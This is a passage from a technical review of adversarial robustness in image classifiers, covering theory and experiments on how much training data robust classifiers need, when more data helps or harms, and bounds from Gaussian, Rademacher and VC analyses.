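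Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with two halves of MNIST contradicts that prediction. In the full experiment, they trained two networks of different designs on one half of the images, and a third network, with the same design as one of the first two, on the other half. Comparing the networks separates the effect of the data from that of the design. The table gives the error that adversarial test images made for one network caused in another, in both directions.

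| Relation between the networks | Smallest distortion (about 0.06) | Distortion enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same half, different designs | 6.25% and 26.2% | 96% and 98% |
| Different halves, same design | 5.9% and 8.2% | 27% and 43% |
| Different halves, different designs | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

At the larger distortion, images made for a network trained on one half of the data caused 8 to 18 times as many errors as noise did in a network trained on the other half, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. The particular training sample clearly mattered too, because transfer was roughly two to four times as frequent between networks that had shared their training images. Changing the network's design affected transfer less than changing the training data.

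Papernot and colleagues repeated the test with smaller samples and more kinds of classifier. They split 50,000 MNIST images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained five models of each kind, one per set. With logistic regression, more than 94% of the adversarial examples made for one model fooled each of the others. With deep networks, at least 49% did. Fewer transferred between models with support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, though for trees this may again reflect the smaller changes made to the images.

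Adversarial examples transferred almost completely between linear models, as one would expect if 10,000 images are enough to determine most of the models' weights. In that case, training a linear model on more images of the same kind would change its weights and adversarial examples very little. Deep networks shared fewer adversarial examples, so which images were sampled for training could matter more for them.

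## Why a robust classifier can need more training examples

Deep networks trained on separate batches of images share only some of their adversarial examples, so part of their weakness may come from the particular images each one was trained on. Schmidt and colleagues asked whether a shortage of training data could by itself cause adversarial examples, even for a learner with no other faults. To prove an answer, they invented a distribution simple enough to analyse completely. A learner can classify data from this distribution almost perfectly after training on one example, but needs many more to withstand an attacker.

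### Two overlapping clouds

In their Gaussian model, an input is a list of d numbers. A fair coin decides the label y, which is +1 or −1, and the input is

x = yθ + σg,

where g is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The inputs of one class form a round cloud centred at θ, and those of the other class form an identical cloud centred at −θ. (In this section θ describes the data, not the parameters of a network.) The learner doesn't know θ. Its length is √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The noise σ can be much larger than that, in which case a single coordinate gives almost no clue to the class and the learner has to combine a great many of them.

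The obvious method is averaging. Multiplying each training input by its label makes all of them point towards θ, and their average is

w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/n.

The classifier then labels a new input by the sign of w·x, which makes it a linear classifier.

Suppose there is only one training example, so that w is θ plus noise. When the classifier scores a new input, the product of the two copies of θ gives a signal of d, and the product of the noise in w and the noise in the input gives a random error of about σ²√d. The signal is therefore about √d/σ² times as large as the error. If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), this ratio is large enough to keep the standard error below 1% for any d. Schmidt and colleagues therefore let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which is about the most noise there can be if one example is to be enough.

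An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can lower the score of a linear classifier by ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the sum of the sizes of the weights. The noise in w does little harm to ordinary accuracy, because it mostly cancels, but it makes every weight bigger and so gives the attacker more to work with. After n examples, a typical weight has size √(1 + σ²/n), and the attacker can lower the score by about 0.8εd√(1 + σ²/n). The signal is still d. It exceeds the attacker's shift only when

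n > ε²σ² / (1.57 − ε²).

Since σ² grows like √d, the number of examples needed grows like ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging reaches a robust error of 1% with a constant times ε²√d examples, for budgets up to 1/4. Their main theorem shows that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. This is nearly 50%, about the same as always giving the same label. The theorem covers deep networks, kernel machines and methods not yet invented, however much computing power they use.

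### Why no algorithm can do better

The proof treats θ as random, with every coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution, and considers how well a learner does on average over all the possible values of θ. Someone who has seen n examples can use Bayes' rule to work out which values of θ remain plausible. They form another normal distribution, centred at

m = n/(σ² + n) × (average of the yᵢxᵢ).

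The factor in front shrinks the average towards zero, because an average of few examples is mostly noise. To this person, a new input of class +1 looks like a draw from a cloud centred at m, and one of class −1 looks like a draw from a cloud of the same shape centred at −m. The list m therefore contains everything this person has learned from the training examples about how the classes differ.

The attacker can calculate m as well, and subtracts it from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. Both clouds are now centred at zero and are identical, so no rule based on the training examples can tell them apart. Whatever the rule, its error rates on the two classes now add up to 100%, which makes its average error 50%. The budget permits the shift if no coordinate of m is larger than ε. Before any data arrive, the coordinates of m behave like independent normal draws with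 a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), so

robust error ≥ ½ × P( √(n/(σ² + n)) × (largest |vᵢ|) ≤ ε ),

where v₁ to v_d are standard normal draws. The largest of d such draws is usually about √(2 log d), which is where the logarithm in the theorem comes from.

Someone who knew θ could still classify the shifted inputs correctly, because the attacker has removed only the part of the difference between the classes that could be learned from the training examples.

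### A worked case

Let d be 100 million, σ be 60 and ε be 0.5. A classifier that knew θ would make practically no errors, with or without an attacker. Its signal is 10,000 when w has length 1, the attacker can remove about 4,000 of that, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 60. Any robust error well above zero is therefore due to a shortage of examples. (The figures below come from the exact formulas, since the simplified versions of the theorems assume less noise.)

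With one example, averaging gives a signal of 100 million against noise of about 36 million, a ratio of 2.78. The standard error is the chance that a normal draw falls more than 2.78 standard deviations below its mean, which is 0.27%. With 20 examples, the standard error is negligible. But each coordinate of m then has a standard deviation of √(20/3,620), or 0.074, and the probability that all 100 million coordinates are below 0.5 is 99.8%. By the theorem, every method still has a robust error of at least 49.9%.

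At 30 examples the same formula guarantees only 1.1%, because a handful of coordinates of m usually exceed 0.5 and the full shift exceeds the attacker's budget. The attacker can still cancel almost all of m by moving those few coordinates by 0.5 and the rest completely. This leaves only the excesses, the amounts by which the largest coordinates of m exceed 0.5. If the excesses, taken as a vector, have length r, the best possible classifier's error rate is the probability that normal noise with a standard deviation of 60 exceeds r. At 100 examples r is about 31, or half a standard deviation, which gives an error of 30%. At 175 examples r is about 141, and the error falls just below 1%. A learner can reach these limits by using the excesses as weights and ignoring every other coordinate.

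| Training examples | Standard error, averaging | Robust error, averaging | Lowest robust error of any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | about 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | about 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 175 | about 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 600 | about 0 | 99.98% | about 0 |
| 700 | about 0 | 22% | about 0 |
| 740 | about 0 | 1% | about 0 |

So the best method needs about 175 times as many examples for robustness as for ordinary accuracy, and plain averaging needs about 740 times as many. The averaging column also shows how misleading a short experiment could be. Going from 1 example to 600 brings almost no improvement under attack, and then the error collapses within the next 140. (Robust error rates above 50% are possible because the attacker can make a bad classifier wrong on both classes.)

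The gap depends heavily on σ, ε and the dimension d. If σ is 2 instead of 60, averaging needs only one example to resist the same attacker. One example is also enough at σ = 60 if ε is 0.003. With d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and σ reduced in proportion to d^(1/4), averaging needs only about 11 examples to reach 1% robust error at ε = 0.5. In this model the gap grows with √d, without limit, but at the size of the images in most experiments it is a factor of about ten.

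### Data that is nearly black and white

MNIST seems to contradict the Gaussian model, since adversarially trained networks do almost as well on its attacked test images as on its attacked training images. Schmidt and colleagues explain the difference with another artificial distribution, the Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1. Each of the two classes has a pattern of +1s and −1s, and the patterns have opposite signs in every coordinate. Each coordinate of an input matches its class pattern with probability ½ + τ and has the opposite sign otherwise.

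Suppose that d is again 100 million and τ is 0.02, so that a coordinate matches its class pattern 52% of the time. One training example is enough for almost perfect standard accuracy. A linear classifier whose weights match the pattern exactly would score an average of 0.04d, but an attacker with a budget of ε could lower that score by εd. At ε = 0.05, the attacker would therefore defeat the classifier on practically every input, and no amount of data would help. For linear classifiers and smaller budgets, Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of examples that, like the Gaussian one, grows roughly as √d.

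A simple nonlinear step removes the need for extra examples. Before classifying, the step replaces every non-negative number with +1 and every negative number with −1. If ε is less than 1, an attacker can turn a +1 into 0.01 but can't push it below zero, so the step restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from a single example is then as accurate under attack as it is on unaltered inputs. The extra examples were needed only because the classifier had to be linear. In the Gaussian model, no such step removes the need for them, because the coordinates can take any value and rounding them doesn't undo the attack.

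Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or almost fully white, and a change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 can't turn one into the other. To test whether this makes MNIST easy, the researchers replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer that removes small departures from black and separately records pixels close to white. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, the layer brought the network close to the best robust accuracy then known, with no other change to its design or training. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs contain many intermediate shades.

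The researchers suspect that many of the defences that had succeeded on MNIST rely on thresholding. If so, MNIST is a poor guide to how much data a robust classifier needs for other images. Two datasets that are equally easy to learn without an attacker can differ enormously in difficulty when there is one.

### From artificial distributions to photographs

Schmidt and colleagues also measured how accuracy grows with the number of real images. They trained convolutional networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 images of digits from house numbers. Each subset contained all the smaller ones and had balanced classes. They trained some networks in the ordinary way and others adversarially with several budgets, then attacked them all with 20 steps of PGD. For every subset and test budget, they kept the best result because they wanted to know what accuracy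 the data allowed, not how one network behaved.

On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching the same accuracy without one. SVHN is the most informative of the three because it is large enough for the accuracy curves to flatten. Standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did, as the Gaussian model predicts. Someone tracking only standard accuracy would therefore have stopped collecting data while more images were still improving accuracy under attack.

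CIFAR-10 has too few images for that kind of comparison, but the performance of the network that reached 47% on attacked test images suggests the same conclusion. It classified about 87% of the unaltered test images correctly. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) report in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that such a network was about 96% accurate on its attacked training images. The network was therefore flexible enough to be robust on its 50,000 training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones. Later methods have narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. According to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the better networks of 2020 and 2021 had a robust accuracy of about 80% on training images and 60% on test images.

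These experiments cover one family of networks and one training procedure, so they don't rule out a method that needs fewer images. The theorem covers all methods, but only for the artificial data.

The theorem shows that a classifier can have adversarial examples purely because its training set is too small, even when the problem is simple, the standard accuracy is excellent and the learning method is the best possible. The lower bound also applies to any harder problem that contains the Gaussian one as a special case. Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why photographs might not be such a problem. First, the noise in real images could be much smaller relative to the differences between classes, which would shrink the gap as it did in the case with σ = 2. Second, the lower bound averages over all possible values of θ, as if every direction were equally likely to separate the classes.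 A learner with suitable prior knowledge could do much better on the values that actually occur. Convolutional networks already have some knowledge of this kind, since their design assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture.

In the Gaussian model, the shift by m works against every learner trained on the same examples, but it has little effect on learners trained on different ones. In the worked case with 20 examples, it would lower the scores of a classifier trained on 20 different examples by only about 0.6%. The model therefore doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between real networks trained on different halves of MNIST.

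The same reservation applies to much of the theory. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, surveyed 77 papers on how properties of the data affect robustness. They concluded that learning a robust model takes more examples than learning an accurate one, and that the number rises with the dimension of the data. They also found that most of the formal results rest on simple artificial distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussian or Bernoulli clouds, whose assumptions are unrealistic for real datasets. (Variants of the Gaussian model give other answers too: unlabelled examples can supply much of the missing information, and in some variants more data makes a robust learner worse.)

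### Bounds that depend on the size of the weights

One way to avoid assuming a particular distribution is to study the class of classifiers a learner chooses from. A class that can fit anything may fit the training set by luck, in which case good results there mean little. Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility. Replace the n labels by coin flips sᵢ, each +1 or −1, and find the function in the class F that matches them best. The complexity is the average of that best match over all the coin flips:

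R(F) = average of [ largest value over f in F of (s₁f(x₁) + … + sₙf(xₙ))/n ].

If the loss never exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the class satisfies

true loss ≤ training loss + 2B·R + 3B√(log(2/δ)/2n),

where R is the complexity of the loss function applied to the class. The same inequality holds under attack if both losses are the worst the attacker can cause. Yin and colleagues calculated how much the complexity then grows.

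For linear classifiers the answer again comes from the attacker's shift, ε‖w‖₁. Suppose the learner may use any weights whose ℓ2 norm is at most W. Such weights can have an ℓ1 norm as large as W√d, and Yin and colleagues prove that the attack adds at most

εW√(d/n)

to the complexity. They also prove that the complexity under attack is never below the ordinary complexity, nor below a fixed fraction of this extra term. Keeping the extra term constant while quadrupling the number of pixels therefore takes four times as many examples. If the limit W applies to the ℓ1 norm instead, the extra term is only εW/√n, and the number of pixels drops out. In experiments on MNIST, penalising the ℓ1 norm did narrow the gap between training and test results under attack, and the gap widened as the number of input dimensions grew.

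For neural networks, a lower bound on the complexity also contains ε√(d/n). The best ordinary bound at the time grew only with the logarithm of the dimension, but it placed additional restrictions on the weights, so the two bounds aren't fully comparable.

Unlike the Gaussian theorem, these results don't prove that a learner must fail. Rademacher complexity governs the largest gap between training and true loss for any classifier in the class, and the classifier that training selects may have a much smaller gap. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) also describes the upper bounds then available as too loose to be useful in many settings, which can mean that they allow an error above 100%. Finding the worst attack on a network is hard, so several researchers replaced the loss under that attack with a larger quantity that is easier to compute. A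 bound on this substitute can limit the robust error on new data. But as *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* points out, it doesn't bound the gap between robust training and test error, which the CIFAR-10 experiment had left unexplained.

### Bounds that hold for every distribution

The other general approach is to find how many examples are enough for any distribution. For ordinary learning, this number depends on the VC dimension of the class, v, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, v is roughly the number of input dimensions. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, a number of examples proportional to v/α is enough to reach an error rate of α with reasonable confidence, and the worst distributions require that many.

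Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that this theory can fail when an attacker perturbs the inputs. Their example uses a set of inputs so far apart that the attacker's perturbation sets don't overlap. Every classifier in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at a few isolated points, each of which the attacker can reach from one of the inputs. No two classifiers share an exceptional point. The VC dimension is at most 1, so without an attacker the class is about as easy to learn as a class can be. Under attack, however, a classifier fails at every input from which the attacker can reach one of its exceptional points.

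A learner can pick a classifier with no exceptional points near the training inputs. But the training set gives no information about where the classifier's other exceptional points are, and they may be near later inputs. For any number of training examples, Montasser and colleagues construct a class of this type on which every learner that must choose from the class has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier for the distribution. They then combine such classes into one that no learner restricted to choosing from it can robustly learn, however much data it has.

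The failure comes from having to choose a single member of the class, which theorists call proper learning. Adversarial training is proper, since it always returns a network of the chosen design. A majority vote of any three different classifiers from the construction avoids the failure. At every point at least two of them answer +1, so the vote is always +1 and the attacker can't change it. This voting rule isn't a member of the class, but improper learners are free to return such combinations. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension. Their bound on the number of examples was sometimes exponential in v, which left open whether robust learning inherently requires that many.

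Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently settled this by proving that a number of examples proportional to v/α is also enough under attack. This result holds for every perturbation set and matches ordinary learning up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri also match the ordinary rate of v/α² when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust and the learner only has to come within α of the best one.

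Both methods are forms of bagging, an old technique that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each part includes each training example with probability one half, and for each part the learner picks a classifier that makes as few errors as possible under attack. The proof leaves out one training example at a time and counts how often an attacked version of the missing example would fool the vote. When it does, at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong at the same attacked point, while every classifier trained with it is right there. A classifier's errors therefore show which examples it was trained without. But a class of VC dimension v can produce only a limited number of different error patterns, far too few to identify many missing examples. The count therefore never exceeds 60v, so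 as a share of the n training examples it shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Montasser proves that for some classes the vote requires a number of classifiers exponential in v, and that a learner training fewer can fail no matter how many examples it has. For linear classifiers and many other natural classes, the number is much smaller.

These results, in which robustness needs no extra data, are consistent with the Gaussian model, in which it needs 175 times as much. A guarantee for every distribution has to cover the hardest one. For linear classifiers with 100 million inputs, that takes at least hundreds of millions of examples, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian clouds are exceptionally easy, needing only one example for ordinary learning and 175 for robust learning. An attacker can therefore make an easy problem much harder without increasing the number of examples needed for the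 hardest ones. Photographs are evidently not the hardest case for ordinary learning, since networks learn to classify them from far fewer examples than these guarantees would require. Robust learning on photographs could therefore need many more examples than ordinary learning, as it does in the Gaussian model.

A robust classifier can also need more examples because it must answer correctly under every permitted change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, for some classes, a learner that is allowed to fail on a small fraction of the changes needs no more examples than an ordinary one. The resulting classifier resists most random changes, but an attacker may still find the ones that fool it.

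For practice, the most suggestive part of the 2026 results is how they overcome the failure of proper learning. In theory, combining many classifiers trained on different parts of the same data achieves the best possible rate. Adversarial training instead produces one network and leaves a large gap between training and test accuracy. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would narrow that gap on real images. If it did, part of the apparent shortage of data would be a limitation of the training method.

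## Cases in which more data fails to help or does harm

In the theorems so far, which concern how many examples a robust classifier needs, extra examples help or at worst make no difference. But some results on adversarial training show that with more examples, an adversarially trained classifier can get worse or fall further behind an ordinary one. It can also do worse under attack than an ordinary one. Judging these results requires comparing the budget ε with the signal, which in simple models is half the distance between the average inputs of the two classes. An attacker whose budget reaches the signal can move both classes to the same place, and then no amount of data will produce a robust classifier.

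### Attackers strong enough to merge the classes

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied how well adversarially trained classifiers do on unaltered inputs as the training set grows. Their data come from two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, much like those of Schmidt and colleagues, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget. When the classifier is trained against a weak attacker, more data always lowers the test loss. With a medium attacker, whose budget is somewhat below the signal, the loss falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. With a strong attacker, whose budget matches or exceeds the signal, the loss may fall at first but then keeps rising.

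The strong regime is easiest to follow in one dimension, where Min and colleagues also simulated error rates. Suppose each input is a single number, with a mean of 1 for the positive class, a mean of −1 for the negative class, and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The classifier labels every input above a threshold positive. The best threshold is 0, which gives a standard error of 15.9%.

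Now suppose the attacker can move any number by up to 1.5. A positive example at x is safe only if the threshold is below x − 1.5, and a negative one only if the threshold is above x + 1.5. Adversarial training therefore treats every positive example as if it were 1.5 further left and every negative one as if it were 1.5 further right. This swaps the two groups, with the positive examples now centred at −0.5 and the negative ones at 0.5. The classifier must still label the right-hand side positive, so a threshold between the two centres fails on most examples. Moving the threshold outwards in either direction reduces the failures.

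| Threshold | Standard error | Robust error at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 69.1% |
| −1 | 26.1% | 62.1% |
| −2 | 42.1% | 53.0% |
| −3 | 48.9% | 50.3% |

With a single training example, such as a positive one at 1, any threshold below −0.5 has zero robust error on the training set. If the learner breaks the tie in favour of thresholds near zero, it chooses one of about −0.5, which has a standard error of 19%. As examples are added, the robust error on the training set approaches the values in the last column, and training moves the threshold further from zero. The standard error rises towards 50% because the classifier eventually gives nearly every input the same label.

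Adversarial training works here, since the robust error falls. But any attacker with a budget of at least 1 can make the two clouds coincide, so no rule can have a robust error below 50%. According to the 2021 version of the paper, the strong regime is included mainly for completeness, because perturbations in practice don't usually exceed the signal.

Min and colleagues prove a similar result for an artificial problem they call the Manhattan model. It has N positions along a street, each with a positive point at height μ above the centre line and a negative point at the same distance below it. The classifier draws a boundary along the street that can step up or down at each position and stays as close to the centre line as the training examples allow. Where there are no training examples, the boundary runs along the centre line and both points get the right label. A positive training example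 forces the boundary down to ε − μ below the line, so that an attack of size ε can't push the example across it. If ε is larger than 2μ, the boundary is then below the negative point, which gets the wrong label.

Every position that appears in the training set therefore costs one error in two, and the average standard error after n examples is

½ × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ).

With 100 positions, this is 0.5% after one example and 32% after 100. The attacker here is even stronger than in the previous model. A budget of μ is enough to move both points at a position to the same spot, and the harm starts only at a budget of 2μ.

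### Attackers just below that strength

The medium regime would be more worrying, because a robust classifier exists there. In the one-dimensional simulations with budgets between 0.7 and 1.0, the standard error rose and then fell as the training data grew. Min and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects of more data, which gives a better picture of the distribution but also gives the attacker more examples to corrupt.

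The shifted clouds suggest a more concrete reason. At ε = 0.9 their centres are at 0.1 and −0.1, still in the right order but close together. A threshold at 0 has a robust error of 46%, compared with 50% for giving every input the same label. A learner needs several hundred examples to tell those two figures apart reliably, and with fewer it can easily choose a threshold far from zero by chance.

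The theorem on double descent has a weaker basis than the simulations. It uses a linear loss, −ywx, where the weight w must lie between −W and W. If u is the average of the yᵢxᵢ, adversarial training picks the w that maximises

uw − ε|w|.

When u is larger than ε in size, the best choice is the full weight in the direction of u. When it is smaller, every nonzero w gives a negative value, so the best choice is w = 0, but the formula in the proof instead gives the full weight in the wrong direction. With the correct weight, the double descent disappears and the average loss falls steadily with n for every budget below μ. For budgets above μ, the loss still eventually rises.

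Min and colleagues also trained support vector machines on two-dimensional clouds centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). More data lowered the test loss at ε = 0.5 but raised it at ε = 0.7, even though that budget was still below the signal. At ε = 0.7, even a classifier that knew the distribution exactly would have a robust error of 34%, compared with 8% without an attack. In the one-dimensional simulations, the corresponding robust error is already 38% at ε = 0.7. So where more data did harm below the signal, no classifier could have been very accurate under attack.

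### A gap that widens while both classifiers improve

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, compares an adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one trained on the same examples. It proves that the gap between their performance on unaltered inputs can grow as the training set does. Adversarial training can therefore reduce standard performance by more when there is more data, but the result doesn't show that robust error rises.

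The model is again the Gaussian one with a linear loss, and each coordinate can be treated separately. Ordinary training gives a coordinate its full weight as soon as there is any evidence about its direction. Adversarial training gives it no weight until the average u exceeds ε in absolute value. The ordinary classifier therefore learns sooner, and the adversarially trained one catches up later, if at all. The table shows the average loss for one coordinate with μ = 1, σ = 2, ε = 0.9 and W = 1, where −1 is the best possible value.

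| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| 25 | −0.99 | −0.60 | 0.39 |
| 400 | −1.00 | −0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1,600 | −1.00 | −0.98 | 0.02 |

Both classifiers improve all the way down the table, even while the gap is growing. (These figures use the corrected weight. The uncorrected formula comes from this paper, where it doubles the gap without changing its shape.) Chen, Min and colleagues prove that the gap keeps growing at least as long as

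n < (σ/μ)² × max( 3/2, 2 log(1/(1 − ε/μ)) ),

which is about 18 examples in this case. The growing stage gets longer without limit as ε approaches μ. Once ε is larger than μ, the gap never closes, because adversarial training eventually ignores the coordinate for good.

They find the same two regimes in linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. With normally distributed inputs, the gap grew throughout their experiment, which went up to 20 examples, even at ε = 0.05. But the gap started at minus infinity, because a line fitted in the ordinary way to one example can be very wrong if the input is close to zero. Adversarial training prevents this by penalising steep lines. The gap's early growth therefore only means that ordinary training is losing its disadvantage.

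In the Gaussian model, the gap closes whenever the budget is below the signal in every coordinate. It stays open when the budget is above the signal in every coordinate, but no classifier can be robust in that case. In the Bernoulli model, which Chen, Min and colleagues also analyse, the gap stays open for any budget above 0.04 when coordinates match their class pattern 52% of the time. This permanent gap comes from restricting the model to linear classifiers, since a classifier that first rounds its inputs would resist any budget below 1.

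### Visible attacks on small training sets

*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) shows that with few examples, adversarial training can produce a higher robust error than ordinary training, even when the attacker is weak enough for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. The paper compares two training methods under the same attacker, whereas the Gaussian lower bound compares robust error with standard error.

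In the model of Clarysse and colleagues, the first coordinate of an input is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, without noise. The remaining d − 1 coordinates are pure noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker may change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so a classifier that uses only its sign never makes a mistake. They call such attacks directed because they concentrate the perturbation on the information that identifies the class. The learner picks the linear classifier with the widest margin, which is the one gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to.

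Suppose r = 12, d = 1,000 and σ = 1, and there are 50 training examples. With so many noise coordinates and so few examples, some combination of the noise coordinates separates the two classes in the training set by chance, with a margin of about √(999/50), or 4.5. The first coordinate separates them by a margin of 6. The learner uses both in proportion to their margins, even though the noise combination does not help classify new inputs.

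In adversarial training with a budget of 4.5, the attack reduces the margin of the first coordinate from 6 to 1.5 and leaves the noise unchanged, so the learner relies on the noise three times as much as on the signal. Under attack with the same budget, the ordinary classifier has a robust error of about 2% and the adversarially trained one about 30%. Clarysse and colleagues prove that when n is below d − 1, robust error rises steadily with the training budget. The theorem also covers ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the changes to all coordinates, but not the ℓ∞ attacks used in most other experiments.

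Testing whether this happens with photographs required attacks that damage the object itself. The researchers built a version of the Waterbirds dataset by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto random backgrounds, and the classifier had to tell water birds from land birds. A workshop version of *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* describes two attacks on the classifier. One adds motion blur to the bird. The other brightens or darkens the bird by adding the same number, between −0.3 and 0.3, to all its pixels. Both attacks have so few settings that the researchers could try every blur size and 65 evenly spaced brightness levels, so these tests are much less likely than a gradient attack to overstate robustness.

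The classifiers were residual networks (a common type of convolutional network) already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Under both attacks, adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when the training set was small, and a lower one when it was larger. With only 20 images, it made the networks slightly less likely to change their answer under attack but raised their standard error by more, so robust error rose slightly.

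The same reversal occurred on subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker could cover a 2 × 2 square of pixels with a black mask. Stopping training early, a standard remedy for robust overfitting, did not remove the effect. With so few images, training against weaker attacks worked better, contrary to the usual advice to train against attacks at least as strong as those expected later.

The task is possible in these cases, since the birds remain recognisable and a perfect classifier exists in the linear model. The failures come from a shortage of data, and in the experiments on photographs more data eliminated them. The practical danger is limited to people who train against visible attacks with very few images, though such training may be common in specialised applications.

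### When fitting the training set perfectly does no harm

In the linear model with 50 examples, the classifier fits every training example but fails on new ones because it has learned noise. But a classifier can sometimes fit its training set perfectly, noise included, and still do well on new inputs, which theorists call benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* identifies when this happens for a simplified transformer trained against attacks.

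Each artificial image in this analysis consists of several patches. One contains the signal, a fixed vector for each class, and the others contain Gaussian noise. The two signal vectors are at right angles and have the same length, ‖μ‖. The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d),

where d is the number of values in a patch and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The outcome depends on n × SNR². If the budget for each patch is well below ‖μ‖ and n × SNR² exceeds some constant, the network learns to attend to the patch with the signal. It then fits the attacked training images almost perfectly and is also robust on new ones. With a moderately larger budget, the attack prevents the attention mechanism from learning, and the network behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but n × SNR² has to be much larger.

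Halving the signal-to-noise ratio therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. This complicates a popular way of enlarging a dataset, which is to add noisy copies of existing images, because the copies raise n but lower the SNR. Once the condition holds, the analysis guarantees that

robust error ≤ exp( −C × d × SNR² × (1 − ε/‖μ‖)² )

for some constant C. The number of examples doesn't appear in this bound. More data gets the network past the threshold, but after that the guarantee improves only with a stronger signal, less noise or a weaker attacker.

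The analysis also proves that every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% once the budget reaches ‖μ‖. A smaller budget of 0.71‖μ‖ is enough to force the error up to 50%, because the attacker can move both signal vectors to the point halfway between them. In one experiment on artificial data, training succeeded with budgets of 2% and 10% of ‖μ‖ but couldn't fit the attacked images at 50%.

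The tests on real images used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The researchers rescaled every image to the same length, added varying amounts of noise, and trained with between 1,000 and 10,000 images on CIFAR-10, up to 6,000 on MNIST and up to 1,000 on Tiny-ImageNet. Robust accuracy rose with both the number of images and the signal-to-noise ratio, and a fairly sharp boundary separated success from failure. The pattern also appeared in a full-sized vision transformer, although the researchers trained only its last attention layer.

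These tests support the general pattern more than the formula. The theorem requires d to be much larger than n², but even a whole CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, while n² is at least a million. The tests also count the entire original image as signal, including anything irrelevant to its class. But the attackers were weak, with budgets between 1% and 10% of the image's length, and more data helped against them on all three datasets.

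## Ordinary training on larger datasets

The datasets used for ordinary training, which takes no account of attackers, have grown from the 70,000 small images of MNIST to collections of more than 20 billion images. If a shortage of data were the main cause of adversarial examples, models trained on the largest collections should be much harder to fool. Experiments that test this have produced conflicting results, partly because they use very different kinds of attack.

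### Robustness that falls and then rises

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, varied the amount of training data directly. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10, using a series of training sets, each containing all the smaller ones. When the real images ran out, they added artificial ones from a generative model that can produce images of a chosen class. They attacked the networks with FGSM, a variant of FGSM with a random first step, PGD, and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small ℓ2 change. They measured robustness as the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after an attack.

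On all three datasets, this share fell as the training set grew and later rose again. The rise began earliest on MNIST, the easiest dataset, and latest on CIFAR-10. It also began later under the Carlini-Wagner attack than under the others. With enough images, almost every attack failed. Sun and colleagues conclude that accuracy comes at the expense of robustness when data are limited, but that the two improve together when data are plentiful. They suggest that a network trained on few examples learns a simple boundary between classes, that more examples make the boundary more intricate and bring it closer to the images, and that only a very large number bring it close to the true boundary.

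The initial fall may partly be a selection effect. The measure includes only images that the network classifies correctly, and a network trained on few images gets mainly the easy ones right.

The later rise matters more because it implies that ordinary training could eliminate adversarial examples, but the evidence for it is weak. The generative model had learned from the same real images, so its pictures added little new information about the true distribution. The networks also became so confident that their gradients nearly vanished. Sun and colleagues regard this as real robustness because they had added no defence that could hide the gradients. But Croce and Hein showed a year later that high confidence is enough to stop PGD, even if the network's decisions don't change.

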